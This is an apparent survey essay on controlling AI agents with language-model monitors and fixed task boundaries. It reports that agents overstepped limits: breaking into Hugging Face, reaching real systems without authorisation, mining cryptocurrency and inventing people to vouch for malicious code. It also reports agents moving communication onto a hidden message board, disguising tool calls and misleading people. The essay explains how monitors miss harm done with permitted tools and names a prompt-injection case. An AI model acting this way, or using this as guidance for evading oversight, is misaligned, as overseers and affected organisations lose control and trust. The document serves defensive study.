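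Another objection is that a monitor judges a command by its text, while the harm depends on its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, summarises what changed, and has a language model compare those changes with the user's request. Tether also runs commands in isolation but applies fixed rules to the results.

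With Caper, 6.7% of 682 tasks with a hidden danger ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six other systems, including auto mode and a rule-based checker. In a second test, where the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, Caper allowed 7.8% of the dangerous cases and blocked 1.0% of matching harmless cases that used the same command. Giving the language model only predicted effects reduced harm but not false alarms. Much of what looks like poor judgement in a monitor may therefore be due to missing information.

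A language model's verdict on an action can also change between runs, and *Parallax* (2026) reports that some of its evaluator's blocks on legitimate actions may not recur. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether monitors judge an identical operation correctly when only its authorisation differs. A direct review got every case right in 22 of 40 sets of cases, and a review that followed a schema did so in 34.

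Supporters reply that people disagree about these cases too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether an agent had authorisation for each of 106 changes and reached a clear majority on only 78. When the right answer is unclear, a rule that always gives the same answer is consistent but still arbitrary. Human disagreement explains why monitors might differ on hard cases, but it doesn't justify one monitor giving two answers to the same question. Trębacz and colleagues accept that auto-review gives up determinism for expressivity.

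Long runs also cause errors. Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of harmless activity. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer, but the commands it was meant to block were blatant.

The hardest objection to answer is that a monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both come from the same company or are the same model. In most of auto mode's misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the monitor treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history. An overeager agent probably makes the same mistake when it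 proposes the action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the agent and the monitor have different jobs, even if the models are similar. The agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the monitor only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. The monitor can also be a different model. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, running Task Shield on the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 92.4% to 4.8%.

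But action D doesn't stand out from the task the way planted instructions often do. If the agent and the monitor have both learned that good customer service means closing complaints, the monitor may approve the email for the same reason the agent wrote it.

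## Can the task boundary be written before deployment?

To write fixed rules, someone must know the task in advance and be able to list what it needs. This is possible for refund tickets, because they all need the same few tools and each ticket supplies its own order number. But nobody can write that list for a request such as "find out why sales fell in March", because the files and databases the agent will need depend on what it finds in the first ones it opens.

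The first disagreement between supporters of rules and supporters of language-model monitors is over whether the task boundary can be written before deployment. *ScopeJudge* argued that no fixed policy can list the scope of a request its writers have not seen. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Engineers can write rules before deployment that apply to every request, but software can also draft rules when a request arrives, before the agent's first tool call. These later rules can take account of the request and still stay fixed for the whole run.

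A survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), treats writing the rules as a separate problem from enforcing them. The distinction matters because a gate can work as designed and still enforce the wrong boundary.

### Which tasks have a boundary

The clearest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who wrote a one-page security policy for each of AgentDojo's four kinds of work and compiled each page into three or four fixed rules. With no attack under way, the agent completed these shares of its ordinary tasks:

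| Kind of work | No rules | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Travel bookings | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messages | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses on travel and banking are small enough to be chance, but the other two are not. Yu and colleagues explain the pattern by where the agent gets its targets. A banking customer usually names the person to pay, or has paid them before, so a rule that permits only those recipients rarely gets in the way, though it does block payment of a bill whose account number appears only on the bill. The Slack rules block the many recipients that the agent finds by reading messages. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and haven't tested it on new kinds of work. If it holds, customer support is a good candidate for fixed rules, because the ticket names the order and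 the shop's database supplies the address.

Longer tasks are also harder to bound. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, had a language model write out the expected sequence of tool calls before the agent began. On tasks of one or two steps, an agent that had to follow this plan exactly did about as well as one with a flexible plan, but its success rate fell sharply on tasks of three or more steps. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, all seven defences they compared did poorly, and one that relies on a strict plan completed no tasks.

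The evidence is mixed on whether coding tasks can be bounded in advance, though coding is often cited as work that can't be. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft a list of permitted commands, files and websites for each task. Even when the agent could not ask for an exception, it kept 94.9% of its usual success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects. It kept 88.8% on operating-system tasks and 78.5% on web tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that coding and system tasks need only a few local operations, while web tasks lead the agent to many different pages.

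However, a bug report about one project describes a narrow coding task, and a boundary would be much harder to write for a request like "tidy up our cloud account". The boundary was also coarse, because an agent confined to the right folder can still delete the wrong file in it.

### Designing a boundary for the support agent

Writing a boundary takes roughly seven steps. For the ticket about order 4812, they might produce the following:

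| Step | Result for order 4812 |
|---|---|
| State the task | Resolve this ticket: refund the order if the shop owes the buyer money, and tell the buyer |
| List the tools, data and destinations it needs | `read_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`; the record of order 4812; the buyer's address |
| Limit arguments, amounts and counts | This order number only; refunds that add up to no more than the price paid; at most three emails |
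| Choose what to block, flag or send to a person | Block other orders and `export_customers`; flag a third email; send refunds above $200 to a manager |
| Check that the agent can do the task inside the boundary | Can it find the price and the address with the permitted tools? |
| Test on legitimate runs and near-misses | Last month's resolved tickets; then $31 on a $30 order, order 4821, and a second full refund |
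| Fix who may change the boundary | The head of support, and never the agent or a customer |

Most of this is the same for every refund ticket, so the shop would write it once and let the harness fill in the order number, price and address.

Designers can easily forget to check that the task fits inside the boundary. Suppose the buyer writes in from a new email address. The boundary lets the agent email only the address on the order, so it can issue the refund but can't reply to the buyer at the new address. The shop could add a tool that hands the ticket to staff. Most boundaries probably need a similar option, so that an agent that gets stuck still has a permitted action to take.

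To test their rules, Yu and colleagues replay them over old runs that succeeded without a gate. They flag any combination of rule and tool where the rule would have refused at least 90% of the old calls. This caught the reversed rule about overdue bills. No airline or retail rule reached the threshold, but one would have refused five of the six flight bookings in successful runs. Most refusals of this kind happened because the agent had made a second change after getting only one confirmation, which the policy arguably forbids. The replay is therefore good at finding badly broken rules, but a person still has to check the cases in between.

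Old runs contain few near-misses, so engineers have to write those themselves. Caldwell and colleagues require anyone who adds a task to their benchmark to supply one run that crosses the boundary and one that stays inside it. They replay both runs to check the task's automatic test. A team could do the same with a few invented tickets.

Zhao and colleagues handle the last step by splitting the rules into two layers. The organisation sets base rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials. The user can edit the rules for the current task but can't override the base rules, because the gate checks those first.

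### Rules from past runs

One way to find out what a task needs is to read what agents did when they worked on it. Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) did this in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* because they wanted to test AutoGPT, an early agent, on the open internet. They audited 1,965 of its outputs, from 422 attempts at 29 tasks such as fixing a typo in a program or looking up a fact on a web page. They used the audit to set out which actions each test should permit.

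In the audit, one of 100 randomly chosen outputs was off-task and none was unsafe, so the researchers had to write 57 bad outputs to test their monitor. An audit like this shows what normal work requires much better than what might go wrong, so it is more useful for writing an allowlist than a denylist.

Their monitor combined GPT-3.5 with a fixed list of permitted files and web addresses. Its F1 was 89.4% with the list and 89.7% without it. This is weak evidence against fixed lists, because the language model caught 98.3% of the bad outputs either way, which left the list almost nothing to add. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers inserted the bad outputs at random, and many probably had no connection to the task.

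Removing the agent's previous step from the monitor's input lowered its F1 the most, to 86.8%. Naihin and colleagues tentatively attribute this to cases where the task description alone did not make clear what counted as on-task.

Reading thousands of outputs is slow, and software can do much of it. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, describe a system that records an agent during a trial period in which users give it only legitimate work. The system then derives two kinds of rule from the logs:

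- **Order of tools.** One tool may follow another only if it did so in at least one recorded run.
- **Inputs to each tool.** The system generalises from the values it has recorded. Many addresses at one company become a pattern that matches any address at that company, and a travel agent's many destinations might become "any city or country".

The same tool gets different rules in different agents. For example, an office assistant's file reader may open documents, while an IT support agent's may open system settings.

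This resembles the table of transitions from the section on conventional classifiers, except that a transition missing from the logs is now forbidden instead of suspicious. The mined rules are much easier to read and edit than a classifier's weights, but they depend more heavily on clean logs. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during the trial period. An overeager agent can break that assumption even without an attacker. If it regularly deletes backups while tidying folders during the trial, the mined rules will permit those deletions.

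One suggestion is to drop rare inputs or have IT staff review them. A frequency threshold would remove occasional mistakes, but also occasional legitimate work, such as a shop's monthly newsletter export, and it would keep any mistake the agent makes often.

### Rules drafted for each task

Mined rules describe the average ticket. To get rules that fit one request, several systems, including Progent and Sapien, have a language model draft them when the request arrives. ClawGuard and DRIFT show how much can stay fixed once the rules are drafted.

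In Zhao and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise three blog posts and save the result in a reports folder. Before the agent calls any tool, the model reads the request, lists the blog's address, the reports folder and the tools for fetching, reading and writing, and forbids shell commands. The user can correct this draft, and code then checks every call. One of the posts contains a planted instruction to send out the user's private key. The resulting call breaks a task rule by using the shell and a base rule by reading a credential file. The agent then saves its summary as normal.

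The model drafts the rules before it reads anything except the user's request, so text planted in a web page can't influence them.

ClawGuard's code allows a call that matches the permitted list, blocks one that matches the forbidden list, and refers anything else to the user. A language model also inspects each add-on skill before its first use. The quality of the drafted rules depends on the model that writes them. With no exceptions available, agents lost 8.1% of their usual success when GPT-5.4 both drafted the rules and did the work, and 21.6% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did both. Zhao and colleagues think stronger models probably write more precise rules.

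DRIFT goes further and plans the order of the calls. Its planner also writes a checklist of arguments, so if a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a booking from London to New York fails even though the agent has used the right tool. Li and colleagues then added the system's other parts one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
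|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan, with a language model judging departures | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with planted instructions removed from tool results | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent also failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. DRIFT therefore lets the agent make calls outside the plan. It allows any that only read data. If a call changes something or contacts an outsider, a language model checks whether it fits the user's request, and DRIFT adds approved calls to the plan. This recovered three-quarters of the lost tasks but more than doubled the number of successful attacks.

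By this stage DRIFT is largely a language-model monitor. A model writes the plan, sorts the tools by risk, judges important departures from the plan and cleans the tool results. A fixed routine decides when to consult the model, so tool calls that follow the plan still don't need its judgement.

Rules drafted from a request are also limited to what the request implies. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, 16 attacks got through. Twelve of them involved two requests to pay a bill, neither of which named the account to pay. A rule drafted from "pay the bill, like last month" can't restrict the account number, because the request doesn't include one.

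### Rules compiled from a written policy

The organisation may already have written the missing rule. A bank's procedures might permit payments only to recipients that the customer has named or paid before, and that rule applies however the customer words the request. With such a rule, Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, stopped every payment to the attacker's account in those tasks. It also refused to pay one of the legitimate bills, for the reason given earlier.

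A NOMOS rule has five parts. One for the shop might be:

```
id         SHOP-03
type       precondition
tools      issue_refund
condition  order_is_delivered
clause     "Refund an order only after delivery."
```

A rule is either a precondition, which blocks the tool until the condition is true, or a prohibition, which blocks it while the condition is true. The last line quotes the policy sentence that the rule came from, so that an auditor can compare the two.

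The compiler works in four passes. It splits the policy into clauses, and a language model turns each clause into candidate rules. Ordinary code then checks the candidates and writes out those that pass. The model runs five times, and the compiler keeps a rule only if it appears in a majority of runs. The model must choose conditions from a fixed list, and the compiler uses the condition to determine whether the rule is a precondition or a prohibition. When the model's choices were unrestricted, it sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the permitted case.

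The checks were essential. Of the 79 candidate rules from the airline policy, 29 had a structural defect, as did 7 of the 53 from the retail policy. Some required the customer to log in, although the airline agent had no login tool. Others required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A frontier model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so drafting rules with a better model doesn't remove the need for checks.

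After merging duplicates, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules, which produced the large falls in violations described earlier. The airline rules also did no worse than 16 rules the researchers wrote by hand, with 47.6% of tasks completed compared to 42.8%. Once the rules are in place, no language model takes part in any decision.

However, the checks can't establish whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. Under the airline's policy, passengers cannot modify basic economy flights but can change cabin. The compiled rule blocked both. In a sample of refusals, all 15 that came from this rule blocked attempts to change only the cabin. Yu and colleagues' own handwritten rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

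The compiler also leaves gaps. It found candidate rules in only 8 of the retail policy's 12 sections. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 involved two clauses it never turned into rules, one on where to send refunds and one on exchanging an item for itself. People also still have to list the conditions and write code to test each one, and the three customer-service areas needed 34 conditions in total. Compilation moves much of the human work from writing rules to preparing these conditions and their tests, which is more worthwhile if many policies can share them.

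### Telling the agent where the boundary is

An agent has to be told about a boundary to follow it, but the boundary must still be enforced. Caldwell and colleagues' ScopeBench measures how often agents cross a boundary stated in their instructions.

The task boundaries in this benchmark depend on small differences. In the helpdesk task described earlier, the permitted and forbidden routes end in the same request for the same ticket and differ only in whether the agent first reassigned the ticket to itself.

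For each task, the graders also have a longer version of the boundary that the agent does not see. It lists the forbidden systems, identities and operations, notes any exceptions and links each prohibition to the sentence the agent received. Maintainers check every new task for unintended ways to reach the answer without crossing the boundary.

Even with this much care, people disagreed about whether the agent had crossed the boundary. Five annotators reviewed 100 runs and were unanimous on 68. They were unanimous on 88.1% of individual calls, so most calls are clear and the doubtful ones are spread over many runs.

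Across eight models, the graders found a violation in 558 of 1,440 runs, or 39%. That figure is somewhat too high, because a later audit confirmed only 36 of 50 violations that the language-model judge had flagged. Applying the same confirmation rate to all the judge's findings would lower the overall violation rate to roughly a third. Agents received the boundary either as a casual message or as a formal document with headed sections, and the format made no consistent difference.

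These results seem to conflict with those of Qu and colleagues, whose coding agent never overstepped in the paired runs where the prompt stated what the user had authorised. This is probably because their agent could finish its work without overstepping, while ScopeBench tasks are impossible to complete within the boundary. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for tasks that have a permitted solution.

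ScopeBench also argues against fixed rules. A simple text match for the secret answer would have found only 46 of the 331 violations that the judge added. Caldwell and colleagues argue that finding the rest would require listing every forbidden host, alias, redirect, identity and operation for each task, though they didn't try it. An allowlist would avoid listing what is forbidden, but it would also be hard to write because security testing involves exploring an unfamiliar system. The helpdesk task is easier, since one rule that blocks the reassignment function would stop the violation.

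Anthropic reached similar conclusions from real incidents. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations in an outside organisation's test environment. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. In one case, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website, so a boundary that identified the target only by name would have been ambiguous.

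In August, Anthropic asked its outside evaluators to adopt several practices:

- Every prompt should state which targets, actions and network connections are in scope and which are not.
- The prompt should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still holds if the environment turns out to be misconfigured.
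- Evaluators should confirm that the challenge is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way.
- A monitor should know the scope of the exercise, and it should alert a person and end the run if the agent leaves it. The monitor can be a model or a set of rules.

Anthropic gives no measurements of how much each practice helps. The solvability check has the best independent support, given how differently agents behaved in ScopeBench and in Qu and colleagues' tests. Evaluators are also unusually well placed to write a boundary because they design the task, the environment and the correct answer.

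### Too narrow, too wide and out of date

Operators usually notice quickly when a boundary is too narrow, because tickets go unresolved and people complain. Such a boundary may also cause some of the behaviour it is meant to prevent. If the rules leave out a tool the task needs, the agent can't complete the task. In that situation, Lee and colleagues' office agents broke workplace rules in about a third of runs. The gate will block whatever it covers, but the agent may then try paths the gate doesn't cover.

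Sending doubtful calls to a person makes a narrow boundary more usable. Agents under ClawGuard kept an average of 87.4% of their usual success without approvals and 95.1% with up to three approvals per task. On web tasks, the figure rose from 78.5% to 91.7%. But Zhao and colleagues measured only whether the agents finished legitimate work, not how well people judge the requests. Users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so a boundary that relies on approval for difficult cases may be wider in practice than it was written to be.

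A boundary that is too wide gives no sign of trouble until something goes wrong. Yu and colleagues compiled the same, unedited travel policy twice with the same model and settings, and got different rules. One version let the agent create a calendar event only if the user had named its title and participants. The other checked only that the user had asked for some kind of change, and it allowed an event that came from a planted instruction. A team that recompiles its rules should therefore compare the new file with the old one line by line, which is possible with rules this short.

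Boundaries also go out of date as tools change. If the shop adds a `send_voucher` tool, an allowlist blocks it until someone writes a rule, while a denylist permits it immediately. Rules mined from logs need a new trial period because no recorded run contains the tool. Abaev and colleagues provide for periodic updates, but each update needs clean logs again. Rules that a model drafts for each task adapt without human help, provided the model interprets the new tool's function correctly.

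Small changes to existing tools can be worse than new tools because nothing visibly breaks. One of Yu and colleagues' rules checked an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`. Because of mismatches like this, five of the six rule-tool pairs in one early set for email, calendar and files never blocked anything. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with those rules and 7.3% with none. Comparing each rule with the tool's list of arguments finds the error in milliseconds. NOMOS repeats several of its checks whenever it loads a rule file, but it makes this comparison only when it compiles the policy. If a developer renamed an argument later, the rule could stop working without warning.

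## How much off-task behaviour stays inside the boundary?

Even if the shop has written a good boundary for its refund tickets and the gate enforces it without bugs, the agent can still email the buyer of order 4812 and press them to drop a complaint (action D), because the boundary permits every part of that call. Supporters of language-model monitors think a lot of off-task behaviour stays inside the boundary like this, while supporters of rules think a well-drawn boundary allows little of it and limits the damage it can do.

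### The limit on detection

The argument against relying on a boundary is short. Let P be the set of permitted actions, and suppose a detector flags a run only if the run contains an action outside P:

```
flag a run (a1, a2, ..., an) only if some ai is not in P
detection rate ≤ 1 − s
```

Here *a1* to *an* are the run's actions, and *s* is the share of off-task runs in which every action is in P. The detector flags none of those runs, however well it is built. Catching them requires a smaller P or another detector that uses different evidence.

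If the rules take earlier actions into account, P becomes a set of permitted runs instead of permitted actions. A second refund can then fall outside P even though each refund alone would be fine. Any off-task run inside P still goes unflagged.

All of this is true by definition, so the real disagreement is about the size of *s*. That depends on how finely the boundary is drawn:

| What the shop's boundary restricts | Off-task actions still inside it |
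|---|---|
| Tools | B, C and D |
| Tools and arguments | C and D |
| Tools, arguments and the number of refunds | D |
| The same, with all emails chosen from fixed templates | None of the four |

The last row has an obvious cost, since the agent could no longer answer an unusual question in its own words.

In Tiffany and colleagues' test of Sapien, the policies left 5–7% of attacks possible on AgentDojo and 15–38% on Toolathlon. These figures give a rough idea of *s* for attacks by outsiders, the only kind of attack in either benchmark. *s* is probably higher for overeagerness, because an overeager agent usually stays closer to its task.

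### Preventing and detecting

If the gate blocks a call to `export_customers`, the shop keeps its data and gets a record of the attempt. If the shop removes the tool instead, the data is just as safe, but the agent can't make an attempt for the gate to record. If the agent misuses `send_email`, for example by pressing customers to drop their complaints, the gate neither prevents the action nor records a refusal. A day without refusals therefore doesn't show that the agent did its job.

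A developer who sells monitoring systems for agents tested their own product and published the results in August 2026. At first, the monitor missed 14 of 54 harmful runs (25.9%) and flagged 41.7% of legitimate runs. The developer then added an accurate declaration of the tools each agent was allowed to use. False alarms fell to zero, but the monitor missed all 54 harmful runs because the agents had done all their harm with declared tools.

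The miss rate of 100% depends on the choice of test cases. If some of the harmful runs had used an undeclared tool, the monitor would have caught those. But the result shows that a false-alarm rate can be misleading by itself. With the declaration, the monitor raised no false alarms on legitimate work, but it lost whatever ability it had to tell harmful runs from legitimate ones. The developer concluded that containing an agent and detecting its misbehaviour must be designed and tested separately.

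Some of the developer's other rules flagged actions that are common in both harmful and legitimate runs. One fired when an agent used administrator rights, and in a set of matched runs it fired on 33 harmful and 33 legitimate ones. With rules like this, the monitor blocked 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of legitimate ones. After the developer demoted those rules, the figures fell to 9.1% and 4.7%.

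Another rule flagged any computing step that used a file the agent had written earlier in the same session, which was a pattern in the Hugging Face incident. But ordinary data pipelines also clean a file, save it and read it back to check it. In the developer's tests, the rule stopped every legitimate pipeline agent, and declaring the agents' tools did not prevent this.

These results come from one person's tests of one system, and the developer has a commercial interest in the subject. Most of the findings are unflattering to the product, which makes them somewhat more believable, but nobody has repeated the tests.

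*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found a similar blind spot with a different method. Gurram intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong value that the tool would accept, such as a different city or another patient's identifier. The agents didn't choose these values, but the resulting calls look the same as those of an agent that opens the wrong patient's record itself.

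One rule in this test's monitor stopped a run at the second failed or badly formed call. It fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a corrupted argument and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one. But across a larger set of 1,085 paired runs, corruption raised the share with a wrong outcome from 52.4% to 74.5%. Most of the damage came from calls that succeeded, which the rule did not detect.

This counts against that particular rule more than against rules in general. Gurram suggests checking a call's arguments against the request, for example whether the patient in the call is the one the user named. A check of this kind did separate corrupted runs from clean ones, though partly because of how the test was built. Like requiring the refund's order number to match the ticket, it puts a call with the wrong patient outside the boundary.

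### A permitted service becomes a channel

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 began by misusing a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI ran its security evaluations in an environment meant to keep agents off the internet. Agents could get software packages only through an internal service that fetched them. This boundary was already fairly narrow, with one service in place of thousands of outside sites. However, many agents shared the service and discovered they could leave messages for one another on it.

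Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents could post on the main board with only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

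A gate that checked only whether each agent was using a permitted service with its normal permissions would have allowed those messages. Later steps, such as taking administrator control of systems, were clearly outside any reasonable boundary. The incident therefore began with permitted actions and then moved beyond them, which gave conventional security tools several chances to notice it. OpenAI's account includes these signals:

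| Date | Signal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Staff saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to exchange messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, a search for open network services | Responders traced it to an evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service | Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in and took the service offline; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
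| 9 July | Network controls refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet | The agent got out through the package service |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual API calls | Responders investigated and stopped the evaluations |

The failure on 27 June was in the response. A conventional alert fired, and the responders correctly linked it to agents using the package service as a message board, but they let the run continue. A language-model monitor might have given them a clearer explanation, though they already had the main facts.

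The response on 5 July was stronger but incomplete. Responders revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and agents set up a new one the day after evaluations resumed.

Between 8 and 13 July, agents reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI failed to detect this until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. The connection refused on 9 July could have been useful evidence, because an agent on a legitimate task had no reason to attempt it. But a refusal helps detection only if someone reviews it, and this one apparently led to no investigation.

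OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Auto-review raised flags when OpenAI replayed the runs, but these would have helped only if someone had acted on them.

Detectors also need an accurate record of what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents disguised some of their tool calls in roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. If an agent could change those logs, it could make an action outside the boundary look like one inside it.

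### An open boundary and an unenforced one

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident that did not involve a breakout. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately gave agents internet access during a security exercise so that they could download tools. It did not tell them to avoid deceiving people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

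In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. An agent with open internet access can ordinarily open accounts, post comments and send emails. As with action D, the problem was the messages' content and purpose. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public identified it as malicious.

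The activity started on 25 July. Three days later, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour, a much better response than OpenAI's in June. However, the alert was about the use of Tor, not the invented people, and AISI then had to review all the runs to find the other cases.

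A purpose-built monitor would also have had difficulty. AISI's technical report notes that expected and unauthorised behaviour in these exercises are hard to tell apart because both can involve offensive operations. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that the agents had such open access to the network. Given that access, and with the models' safety filters also turned off, he found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising. On that view, the main failure was in prevention.

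General security tools can't be relied on to detect an agent either. In a separate exercise at AISI, agents looked for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's systems, and a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity.

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the boundary existed only in the prompt, because the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found the problem by reviewing 141,006 old runs. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

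This case doesn't support the argument that rules miss permitted actions. The agents were supposed to have no internet connection, so a simple network rule could have blocked or reported every connection to an outside machine. Anthropic thinks that checking the network paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

OpenAI later disclosed a similar case involving the same outside evaluator, Irregular. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the later disclosures have the same underlying cause as Anthropic's, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who blamed ambiguity between the companies about how to run the tests with internet access. If the people involved had different boundaries in mind, a gate could have enforced only one of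 them.

The models might still have been unsafe inside the test if the connection had been closed. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company later identified two alignment problems as well: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with those problems could misuse whatever tools it still had without the connection.

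### When a firewall caught the agent

Simple rules have sometimes given the first warning of behaviour that nobody expected. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security-policy violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

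The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had diverted computing power to mining and opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine, though neither was part of any task it had been given.

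The firewall could detect the activity without information about the agent's tasks, because none of them called for mining cryptocurrency or probing internal systems. It could show that something was wrong on the servers, but the team needed the agent's own logs to find the cause. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the researchers responded by tightening the model's restrictions.

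The useful alerts in the OpenAI, AISI and ROME cases all came from ordinary security tools, which detected conspicuous side effects: a port sweep, an outage, Tor traffic and mining. An agent that misuses a permitted tool may produce none.

These cases also can't show what share of off-task behaviour the tools catch, because an incident that sets off no alarm often stays unknown. Anthropic's review is more informative because it covered old runs whether or not they had looked suspicious at the time. No alarm had alerted the company to any of the six runs.

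### Signals that don't depend on the boundary

Even if every action is permitted, the number of actions can be suspicious. Most agents that install software don't need to exchange thousands of messages through the package service. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. The developer's monitor missed a reconstruction of that scan because its rules flagged changes in behaviour, and scanning one more target barely changes the behaviour. A fixed limit on the number of machines an agent may contact would probably have caught it.

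Conventional classifiers can also flag unusual use of permitted tools, so they aren't limited in the same way as boundary-based detection. But a classifier can't separate two runs that have the same features. The developer tested whether any of 14 properties of agents' runs could predict when a noisy rule was right. The best had an AUROC of only 0.570, on a small set of 40 runs.

The task itself may be a better clue. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, or 22% of the 898 total. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were from this group. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed the agents. Evaluators can know before a run starts whether any model has solved the task and how much reasoning the agent is allowed. Nobody has shown that these facts work as a detector,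 but they could help people decide which runs to monitor most closely.

### Making the inside smaller

A boundary doesn't detect harm inside it, but supporters of rules can still argue for narrowing it, because an agent with fewer permissions can do less damage even if nobody notices what it does.

The boundary for order 4812 permits up to $30 in refunds, the amount the buyer paid, and up to three emails to one address. An agent that misbehaves inside the boundary can therefore lose the shop at most $30 in refunds on this ticket and send bad emails to only one customer. These limits hold even if every detector fails, provided the gate works.

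Tiffany and colleagues' results support this argument. Their narrower policies ruled out far more of the Toolathlon attacks than a simple allowlist of tools did, which left fewer for a detector to catch.

The developer who measured the effect of declaring tools also replayed reconstructions of the published incidents. Without a declared boundary, the monitor stopped none of the harmful steps in Anthropic's three cases. With a declared boundary, it stopped 80.0%, 66.7% and 83.3% of them, and the first block came within three steps. The developer considers these figures nearly worthless because both the rules and the reconstructions were written with knowledge of what had happened. The figures are still consistent with the simpler point that an enforced network boundary would have stopped those incidents early.

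In the Hugging Face case, the same replay showed no benefit from declaring a boundary. The monitor stopped 13 of 16 key steps with or without one, because its data-flow rules caught all 13.

A narrow boundary limits the harm from each run, but the harm can still add up across runs. If the shop handles 1,000 tickets a day and each permits a $30 refund, an agent that refunds people who don't qualify could cost up to $30,000 a day without making a forbidden call. A daily limit on total refunds would reduce that loss but delay legitimate refunds on busy days.

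Adding up vaguer signs of risk across sessions is harder. The developer's first version passed all 24 of its tests but could never have raised an alarm. The corrected version increased false alarms by a factor of 2.16 to 5.42.

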